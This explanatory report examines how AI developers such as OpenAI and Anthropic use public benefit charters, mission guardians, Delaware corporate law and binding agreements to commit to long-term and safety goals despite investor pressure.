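# Governing AI Developers for Long-Term Goals: Missions, Boards and Binding Decisions

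## Why would an AI developer need special rules to serve long-term goals?

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some say they exist for more than profit. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives its legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Both companies also sell products and raise money from investors who want a return.

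To keep financial interests from overriding their missions, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a mission guardian, a person or body with power over the company that is meant to protect its purpose and does not answer to investors. OpenAI's guardian is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Most companies have no mission guardian, and the reasons for adding one make sense only once you know how an ordinary company works.

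### Who controls an ordinary company

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules apply to them. Shareholders meet once a year to elect directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, provides otherwise. The directors form the board, which hires and fires the chief executive and either runs the company or supervises the people who do. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* generally lets holders of a majority of the votes remove a director with or without cause.

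Directors also owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and keeping their own interests out of it. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide. Courts enforce loyalty more strictly than care. As the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, when most of a board has a conflicting interest in a deal, the directors generally have to show that it was entirely fair to the company. On care, judges step in only for gross negligence, and even then the company's certificate of incorporation can spare directors from paying damages. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision that an unconflicted board made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly.

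Directors who delay a risky product to protect the company's reputation are unlikely to lose in court, and face a greater risk of being voted out by shareholders at the next election. They must also be able to justify the decision as eventually benefiting shareholders. An ordinary board that openly gave up profit for the sake of strangers would be on weaker legal ground. A public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, relaxes this constraint by requiring directors to balance shareholders' interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit.

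The rule of one vote per share is a default. A company's certificate of incorporation can create share classes with different voting and economic rights, and can let one class elect its own directors. Founders often use such classes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Share classes can also serve a mission. Anthropic's trust holds a single share that carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect most of the board.

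### Harm that lands outside the firm

In a hypothetical case, a developer could earn $2 billion by releasing a finished model now, but there is a 1% chance that the model causes $500 billion of damage. The developer can bear at most $20 billion of that, because it would then have no money left and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

The firm's expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, which is well below its $2 billion gain, so it releases the model. Society's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which exceeds the gain by $3 billion, so society would be better off if the firm didn't release it.

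On these numbers, the firm should hold back only if the chance of disaster exceeds 10%, while society should want it to hold back if the chance exceeds 0.4%. When the chance falls between those figures, even an honest firm with accurate estimates makes the wrong choice for everyone else.

This calculation is crude. It ignores what users gain from the model, and another $3 billion of benefit to them would bring society back to break-even. It also treats the 1% as known, when in practice the developer may be guessing. And real directors have consciences and would live with the consequences like everyone else. But the example doesn't depend on greed or stupidity, and lawsuits afterwards cannot solve the problem, because no one could pay for $480 billion of the damage.

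Developers themselves warn investors about harm on this scale. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's filing includes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning doesn't estimate how likely such harm is, but the loss it describes would fall mostly on people who own no shares. The hope behind a mission guardian is that someone with real power will use the $500 billion figure instead of the $20 billion one.

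### Promises that get expensive

Even if the developer sees all this and promises to hold back dangerous models, it may not keep that promise. The standard analysis of this kind of problem comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still end up with a worse result than if it had committed to a rule in advance.

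The simplest example in "Rules Rather than Discretion" is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. The government announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are built, it will make sense to protect them, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today will no longer be best when it has to be carried out.

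The mathematics is short. Let x₁ be what people do now, x₂ what they do later, π₂ the policy the government will set later, and S the welfare of society. People choose x₁ partly by predicting π₂. A government that fixes π₂ in advance therefore counts this term when it looks for the best policy:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how far the expected policy shifts people's earlier decision, x₁. The second is what that shift is worth to society, directly and through its effect on what people do afterwards. A government that waits until the later period to choose its policy treats x₁ as fixed and leaves out the term, so it picks a worse policy unless one of the factors is zero.

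Even a far-sighted decision-maker can need special rules. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the entire future and wants exactly what the citizens want, but nothing makes the later decision-maker care about expectations that have already influenced people's behavior. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research.

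The argument applies fairly well to an AI developer. Early on, a promise to withhold any model above some danger level requires no sacrifice, because no such model exists. Meanwhile, the promise attracts cautious researchers, earns customers' trust, and may persuade legislators that they can wait. If a model later exceeds that level, keeping the promise could mean giving up $2 billion, after the researchers have already joined and the legislators have already waited. Anyone who can foresee this should discount the promise from the start. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* says the public does the same with "cheap talk" from officials who can change their minds.

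A company may find it harder to serve long-term goals than the government that Kydland and Prescott model, whose goals never change. Companies gain new investors, staff and rivals, and can gradually lose a purpose without anyone deciding to drop it, a process called mission drift.

The remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise hard or impossible to abandon later. Henderson, the editor of *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*, gives the example of the US Constitution and the independent courts that enforce it. Such devices can also do harm. A rule against bailouts under any circumstances would deny help even to a flooded family whose river had hardly ever flooded before. A developer locked into a danger test from several years ago might have to shelve a harmless model, or might release a harmful one that the old test fails to catch. The practical problem is to make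 a promise that is hard to escape under pressure but still possible to correct.

### The ladder of bindingness

Developers' promises come in five levels of firmness, from a slogan that any manager can drop to a statute that only a legislature can change.

| Rung | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Management, at any time | In practice, nobody |
| Published policy | The company, by whatever procedure it has set itself | Management and the board; outsiders mainly where the policy misled them |
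| Certificate of incorporation | The board and shareholders together | Shareholders and directors, in court |
| Enforceable agreement | The parties, jointly | The other party, in court |
| Statute | The legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts, and sometimes the people harmed |

A company's public statements about safety are a weak form of commitment. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation at a Hamburg conference, cites a case against the carmaker Tesla in which a federal court treated phrases such as "absurdly safe" as sales talk too vague to sue over. An appeals court agreed in December 2025.

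A published policy is more specific. The most important kind is a safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI wrote this rule itself and can change it.

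Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must propose most amendments to a company's certificate before a majority of the outstanding voting stock can approve them. If the certificate requires a larger majority for some action, removing that requirement takes the same larger majority. A class of shares also gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. This helps a guardian that holds its own class, provided the original documents don't allow a way around that vote. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a legal casebook, calls these limits effective constraints but warns that a certificate is not a "forever" contract.

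How well these rules work depends on who controls the company. If one person controls both the board and most of the votes, neither can act as an independent check on the other. A charter purpose can also be short-lived, as it was at xAI, the developer Elon Musk founded. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023, with a duty to benefit society and the environment. In May 2024 it amended its charter again and dropped that status, but it continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year.

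An enforceable agreement lets someone outside the company object. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. According to Stokel-Walker, it confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model's release. OpenAI cannot revise those terms alone, though enforcement depends on the attorney general being willing to act.

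A statute binds every developer, including those that promised nothing. It also constrains directors without any special corporate structure, because Delaware's duty of loyalty forbids them to break the law for profit. But a commitment that is harder to escape is not necessarily more specific. A certificate of incorporation that commits a company to benefiting humanity requires very little in particular, while a company policy can name the exact test that a model must pass.

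### The case for ordinary companies and good regulation

Someone can accept everything above and still think that mission guardians are a mistake and that governments should instead regulate ordinary companies well. In the invented case, a regulator who could block release until the chance of disaster fell below 0.4% would fix the problem for every developer at once. Directors would have to comply, and shareholders could still remove bad managers.

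Guardians are a few people whom the public did not elect and investors cannot dismiss. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that legal form can give discretion to people committed to a mission but "never guarantees the choice". Nothing forces a guardian to use the $500 billion figure. Investors also have a complaint, because according to Anthropic's filing, buyers of its public shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

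These are good objections, but they depend heavily on the regulation being good. The Hamburg presentation also stresses that decisions about training, testing and release happen inside companies, and argues that the European Union's AI Act largely reproduces structures that companies had built first. If officials learn about a danger mainly from the developer, it still matters who runs the developer. Courts usually act after the damage is done. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user, with awards of $4.2 million and $1.8 million. Companies can pay sums like that, so the threat of them can change behavior, but no court can collect $500 billion from a firm that has $20 billion.

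Regulation can suffer from the same problem, since Kydland and Prescott were writing about governments. In their example, a government that has said it will not protect houses on a flood plain does so once people have built there. Similarly, a legislature that promises strict rules may not impose them once an industry has grown up around lax ones. Regulation is still the better tool wherever officials can measure a risk before release and have the power to act on it. The argument for guardians is strongest where officials cannot yet do both.

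### Who controls the main developers

Anthropic began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its share structure. The Future of Life Institute lists three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, simply as for-profit companies.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Mission guardian |
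|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation chooses every director | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Publicly traded PBC | The LTBT elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote for the other three | LTBT |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary public company | Alphabet's shareholders, with extra votes for the founders' shares | None |
| Meta | Ordinary public company | Shareholders, with extra votes for Mark Zuckerberg's shares | None |
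| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | Elon Musk, mainly through shares with ten votes each | None |

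## What do mission statements and public benefit charters oblige a developer to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic write their missions into their certificates of incorporation, because Delaware requires every public benefit corporation to state its purpose there. Google, Meta and xAI state theirs in letters, websites and investor filings. In its annual report, quoted in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Meta promises "personal superintelligence".

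| Developer | Stated purpose | Where it appears | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Certificate of incorporation | Board and shareholders |
| Anthropic | Responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity | Certificate of incorporation | Board and shareholders |
| Google | Organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful | Company statements | Management |
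| Meta | Deliver "personal superintelligence" | Company statements and investor filings | Management |
| xAI | Understand the universe | Company statements | Management |

OpenAI's mission describes an outcome, which OpenAI could in principle serve without building anything. Anthropic's describes an activity, developing and maintaining AI "responsibly", so Anthropic's board would find it harder than OpenAI's to reconcile giving up AI development altogether with its certificate.

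### How the wording has changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its first certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain and irrevocably dedicated its property to research on safe AI, according to *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026).

OpenAI later included the word "safely" in the mission it reported to the US tax authority, then removed it. On its form for 2022, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, compared the forms and takes the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit above safety.

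The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had published almost the same sentence in 2018, while it was still a nonprofit with no investors, so it may have copied its older wording onto the form. A line on a tax form also doesn't bind directors the way a certificate does. Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger. The missions of the Foundation and the commercial company don't mention safety, so anyone who accuses either board of neglecting it must first argue that safety is part of benefiting humanity. The old wording made that argument unnecessary, though it isn't a hard one to make.

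Anthropic also changed its wording, but this drew much less attention. Willison (2026) quotes the company's 2021 certificate, which committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity", which added a time horizon and dropped the three kinds of improvement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained the certificates from the state of Delaware and shared them, so outsiders can compare the wording.

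Google's motto, "Don't be evil", is an example of a less binding commitment. The founders featured it in the prospectus for the company's 2004 stock market listing, but it never had legal force (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). In 2018 Google moved the motto from the opening of its staff code of conduct to the last line.

That same year Google made a far more precise promise. After employees protested its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, it published AI Principles that named four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. An employee could have checked a proposed contract against that list.

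In February 2025 Google deleted the list. In the revised principles, it promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help governments protect national security. Google didn't need a shareholder vote or anyone else's permission to make the change.

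### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's most detailed statement of its mission is the Charter, a one-page set of principles from April 2018. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI says it will try to build such systems itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so safely.

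The Charter's commitments come under four headings:

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".
- **Long-term safety.** It promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt it.
- **Technical leadership.** It argues that it has to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.
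- **Cooperative orientation.** It promises to work with other institutions, and expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it publishes.

Under its long-term safety heading, the Charter also commits OpenAI to help a competitor in some circumstances. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but the Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger.

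Few companies have promised anything like this, and OpenAI could lose its whole business by keeping the promise. The promise is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously enough and is likely to succeed in time. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, yet the two companies still compete, and nobody outside OpenAI can require it to explain why the condition has not been met. Competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, might also limit what the two could agree to.

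The Charter also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas finds it hard to see how such a broad duty can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". A more basic problem is that Delaware's PBC statute, which covers OpenAI's commercial arm, specifically states that directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the company's mission.

### What Delaware's statute requires

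The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* is short, and most of what matters is in four of its sections.

Section 362 requires a PBC to name one or more "specific public benefits" in its certificate. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on at least one category of people, entities, communities or interests other than the shareholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific or technological, among many other kinds. The statute sets no minimum size for the effect, and a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity seems to qualify as easily as a narrow one.

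Section 365(a) contains the central duty. Directors must run the company in a way that balances three things:

1. the shareholders' financial interests;
2. the best interests of people materially affected by what the company does;
3. the public benefit named in the certificate.

The statute doesn't weight or rank the interests a board must balance. A board can put profit first in a particular decision, as long as it has actually balanced profit against the other interests. OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, which requires the directors of its commercial arm to consider only the mission.

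Under Section 365(b), directors making a decision that involves this balance satisfy their fiduciary duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The hypothetical developer discussed earlier could earn $2 billion by releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. If it were a PBC, its directors could count the full $500 billion and hold the model back. They could also release it, reasoning that users would benefit greatly, that the revenue would pay for safety research, and that the 1% was only a guess. They would lose their legal protection only if a court found that no sensible person could agree with them, so the law would probably protect either decision.

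Section 365(c) adds two more protections for directors. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. A director with a billion dollars of shares can vote on a release that would raise the share price. And if directors without a conflict fail to strike a proper balance, this does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

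Section 366 requires a report at least every two years. It must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and standards and also makes the assessment.

By default, Delaware doesn't require a PBC to report every year or to the public, although Ebrahim writes that a PBC must do both. The company only has to send its report to shareholders, but if it has many public shareholders, the report would be hard to keep private. Outside evaluations, a director responsible for the public benefit, and public annual reports are optional in Delaware, but Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020) notes that many other states require such measures.

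### The first court test

Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon, but judges have said little about the duties of PBC directors. The most important ruling so far concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students.

MPower ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its largest lenders offered it $20 million if it converted the debt it owed them into shares. The deal would raise their stake from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to the summary in *Delaware Chancery* (2026). A committee of independent directors approved the deal, and other shareholders sued.

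They relied on a rule from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. Once an ordinary board decides to sell control of a company, it must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. On July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, held that directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs) have no such duty. The court contrasted them with directors of ordinary corporations, who must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026).

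Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the court permanently dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not alleged enough to overcome section 365(b). The court left open whether judges should look more closely than usual when a PBC sells control. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* reports that the court suggested the name "PBC enhanced scrutiny" for such a test but did not work out what it would involve.

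The ruling legally protects directors who pursue a company's mission. In this case, though, it protected directors who had handed control to creditors, and the court did not have to decide whether students were better off. An AI developer's board that favored its investors could rely on the same protection.

### What Twitter's board could not weigh

Elon Musk's purchase of the social network Twitter shows what an ordinary board has to leave out when it decides on a sale. In April 2022 Musk offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a takeover defense, then accepted his offer. When Musk tried to withdraw, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

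Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Ortutay's article that Twitter's directors would have had to sell to Musk even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum, because his offer was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth.

That is slightly too strong, because Delaware lets an ordinary board turn down a bid it honestly and reasonably considers too low. But Twitter's directors would have needed a reason connected to shareholders' returns, and doubts about how Musk would treat users would not have been enough. If a second bidder had offered $50 in cash and a firm commitment to keep Twitter's moderation rules, a board that had decided to sell would have had to prefer Musk's $54.20, provided he could pay.

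If Twitter had been a PBC with a stated purpose such as healthy public debate, its directors could have accepted the $50 bid, or refused both bids because of the likely effect on users, but they would not have been obliged to do either. Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must balance" the interests involved, and a board might reasonably have decided that $44 billion outweighed its worries about Musk. A PBC charter removes a legal obstacle to refusing a high bid, but shareholders who wanted the money could still have tried to replace the directors at the next election.

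For an AI developer, the buyer might be a company with weaker safety rules, or a government that wants a model for surveillance. The same freedom would help OpenAI if it had to honor its promise to assist a rival. An ordinary board would find it very hard to explain to shareholders why it had stopped competing when it might still win.

### Who can sue

Section 367 limits who can sue directors for failing to balance competing interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

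For a company with N shares outstanding at a price of P dollars, the number needed is:

the smaller of 0.02 × N and 2,000,000 ÷ P

Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83.00 each, so a shareholder would need 24,097 shares to meet the $2 million rule. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the value of the whole company at $1.5 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. Two percent of those would be about 360 million shares, worth $30 billion. The $2 million rule therefore reduces the required holding by a factor of about 15,000.

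Shareholders can also combine their holdings. A hundred people with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000 per person, would just qualify. The test applies on the day they sue, so they would need some margin. If the price had halved to $41.50 by then, they would need 48,193 shares between them.

OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the full 2% threshold applies. That was $10 billion of stock at the $500 billion valuation Ebrahim cites from early 2026. The Foundation, with about 26%, and Microsoft, with about 27%, easily meet the threshold, but an ordinary employee with shares would not. Listing the stock would therefore do more to expose OpenAI to this kind of lawsuit than any change to its mission.

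Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to guard the company's mission, appears unable to sue under section 367. Its single share is far less than 2% of the total, and it is hard to see how a share the trust cannot sell could have a market value of $2 million. If the trustees thought the board was neglecting the mission, they would have to use their power over directors instead.

### Why the public still has no claim

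A $2 million threshold is low for an investment fund, but it only helps shareholders. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model cannot sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, because section 367 bars the claim and the directors owe that person no such duty under section 365(b).

A victim who bought $2 million of stock afterwards would usually still be too late to sue, because Delaware generally requires the shareholder to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. Most suits of this kind are also derivative, meaning the shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

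People can still sue over the harm itself. Several families have sued OpenAI for negligence or wrongful death, and they could also sue a company with no mission on those grounds. Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could, in principle, sue OpenAI for straying from its duty to humanity. This is most plausible for the nonprofit Foundation, since attorneys general have long supervised charities. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also rested on its nonprofit promises. It is less clear that the attorney general could sue the commercial company, because section 367 covers "any" action to enforce the balancing duty and makes no exception for public officials.

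### How a company stops being a PBC

A company can also escape the balancing duty by dropping PBC status. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the outstanding shares to approve this, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough, as Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) explains. The same change lowered the threshold for becoming a PBC, which had also been two-thirds. Veeva Systems, a software company that went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, became a PBC in 2021.

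The lower threshold matters at Anthropic because, according to its filing, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Under the current default, the founders could supply the whole majority needed to drop PBC status, whereas the old rule would have required almost 17 percentage points more from other shareholders. The board would still have to propose the change, and a company's certificate can require a larger vote than the statute does.

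xAI, which came under Nevada's rules and not Delaware's, shows how little may stand in the way when one person dominates a company. Its year of still claiming benefit status in court after dropping it suggests how hard it can be for outsiders to notice such a change at a private company. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* calls the choice of legal form a "governance signal".

The change's effect on xAI's products is harder to determine. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's cautious prospectus with the one SpaceX filed after absorbing xAI. SpaceX's prospectus advertises "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes for xAI's chatbot, Grok. But a typical benefit statute would not have forbidden those modes. xAI's directors could have approved them while the company was still a benefit corporation, by deciding that users were better off with more choice.

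### Is "the benefit of humanity" too vague to breach?

One complaint about these missions is that a company can describe almost any decision as good for humanity. It can defend releasing a model early by citing diseases the model may help to cure, or waiting by citing disasters the delay may have prevented. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about how to measure a public benefit.

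Some people who work with the PBC form share this worry. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, probably the best-known PBC. He told Latsonas that the form can slide into "greenwashing", and that boards can shield their decisions from real scrutiny by invoking one of several aims. Investors also have reason to dislike this flexibility, because a chief executive who misses every financial target can say that the mission came first. MPower's minority shareholders have already found it hard to challenge a PBC board over money.

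Directors can breach even a vague mission. Anthropic's directors would struggle to call it responsible to sell a dangerous model to the highest bidder without asking what the buyer wanted it for, and OpenAI's directors could hardly say that AGI benefited all of humanity if they reserved it for a single government. But directors rarely face choices like these. They are more likely to disagree about whether to test a model for another six weeks, which neither mission settles.

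In a dispute, shareholders would probably do better to challenge how the board made its decision than whether the decision served "humanity", because section 365(b)'s requirement that decisions be "informed" is much more definite. Directors who approved a release without looking at the safety results would risk losing that section's protection, whatever their certificate said about the long term.

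Defenders of broad missions reply that vagueness leaves room for judgment. OpenAI's 2015 certificate could not have listed the dangers of the models the company sells now, and a company bound to such a list might guard against the wrong things. A broad purpose lets directors respond to unforeseen risks without having to justify caution as profitable for shareholders.

This is a good defense of flexibility, but it doesn't explain why every part of the arrangement has to be loose. Delaware lets a company use its certificate of incorporation to make an unjustified failure to balance interests count as bad faith, require a published benefit report every year, and have an outside body set the standard. A developer could adopt all of these terms without predicting what its future models will be able to do.

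Without such terms, a public benefit charter mostly permits directors to put humanity ahead of profit and protects them if they do. The choice remains theirs, so it matters a great deal who appoints them.

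## How does OpenAI's nonprofit control the company?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also halt the release of a model. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* called this "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Critics mainly object that the Foundation and the company have almost all the same directors.

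### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI was only a nonprofit for its first four years. It had no shareholders whose returns could compete with the mission, but having no shares to sell made it difficult to raise capital and give employees equity, as Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, explained in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

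In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk went to court, and dozens of California nonprofits objected.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence, because they supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. On October 28, 2025, it completed the recapitalization,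 which changed who owns which kinds of shares.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the abandoned proposal and the final result. The group, a coalition of lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI staff, campaigned against the restructuring but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the proposal.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
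|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors; can block safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

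### What the nonprofit gave up, and what it received

The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps.

Whether that was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Let C be the total payout to owners at which the caps are reached, and T the total that OpenAI eventually pays out. Under the old terms, once T passed C, the nonprofit would have received roughly:

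0.02C + (T − C)

Under the new terms the nonprofit receives 0.26T, leaving aside the warrant and any later dilution. The old and new terms give it the same amount when T is about 1.3 times C. If OpenAI pays out less than that, the nonprofit is better off with its new stake. If OpenAI pays out far more, the nonprofit is much worse off, and the caps existed for that case. OpenAI never published the caps in force when it dropped them, so outsiders can't calculate the break-even point in dollars.

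OpenAI said it dropped the caps because they made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). This is only half convincing, because if competition keeps profits modest, OpenAI would never reach the caps, and keeping them would cost investors little. But investors pay partly for the small chance of an enormous return, so the caps would have made it harder for OpenAI to compete with uncapped rivals for funding.

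The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI has pointed to the warrant in response, but it hasn't disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could receive from it.

The nonprofit also gave up its right to govern AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's license excluded them. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and decided not to sell it. The Foundation would now have to act through the SSC or by replacing directors, and Microsoft's license no longer excludes AGI.

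The Foundation gained a great deal of money to give away. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or preparing society for AI's risks. OpenAI expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion within a year across these and other programs. That is about half a percent of its stake, now worth close to $200 billion, whereas US law would require a private foundation to spend around 5%.

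### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI made similar commitments to both states. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) sets them out most clearly. Either side can enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court, but ending it requires both to agree. Several of its clauses determine how much control the Foundation has.

**Appointing directors (paragraph 2).** The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the "sole power" to appoint directors of OpenAI Group. It can also remove them, but that power is not described as "sole" because other shareholders can remove directors too. The Foundation's board could later give up the Class N shares.

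**Approving major changes (paragraph 7).** OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, or amend its governance guidelines. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares and, generally, to let other shares vote in director elections. The Foundation can also veto amendments that would single out the Class N shares for harm. Investors therefore can't use an ordinary shareholder vote to remove the Foundation's powers from the certificate of incorporation.

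**Considering only the mission (paragraph 8).** On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of the risky model, they would have to ignore the $2 billion it would earn.

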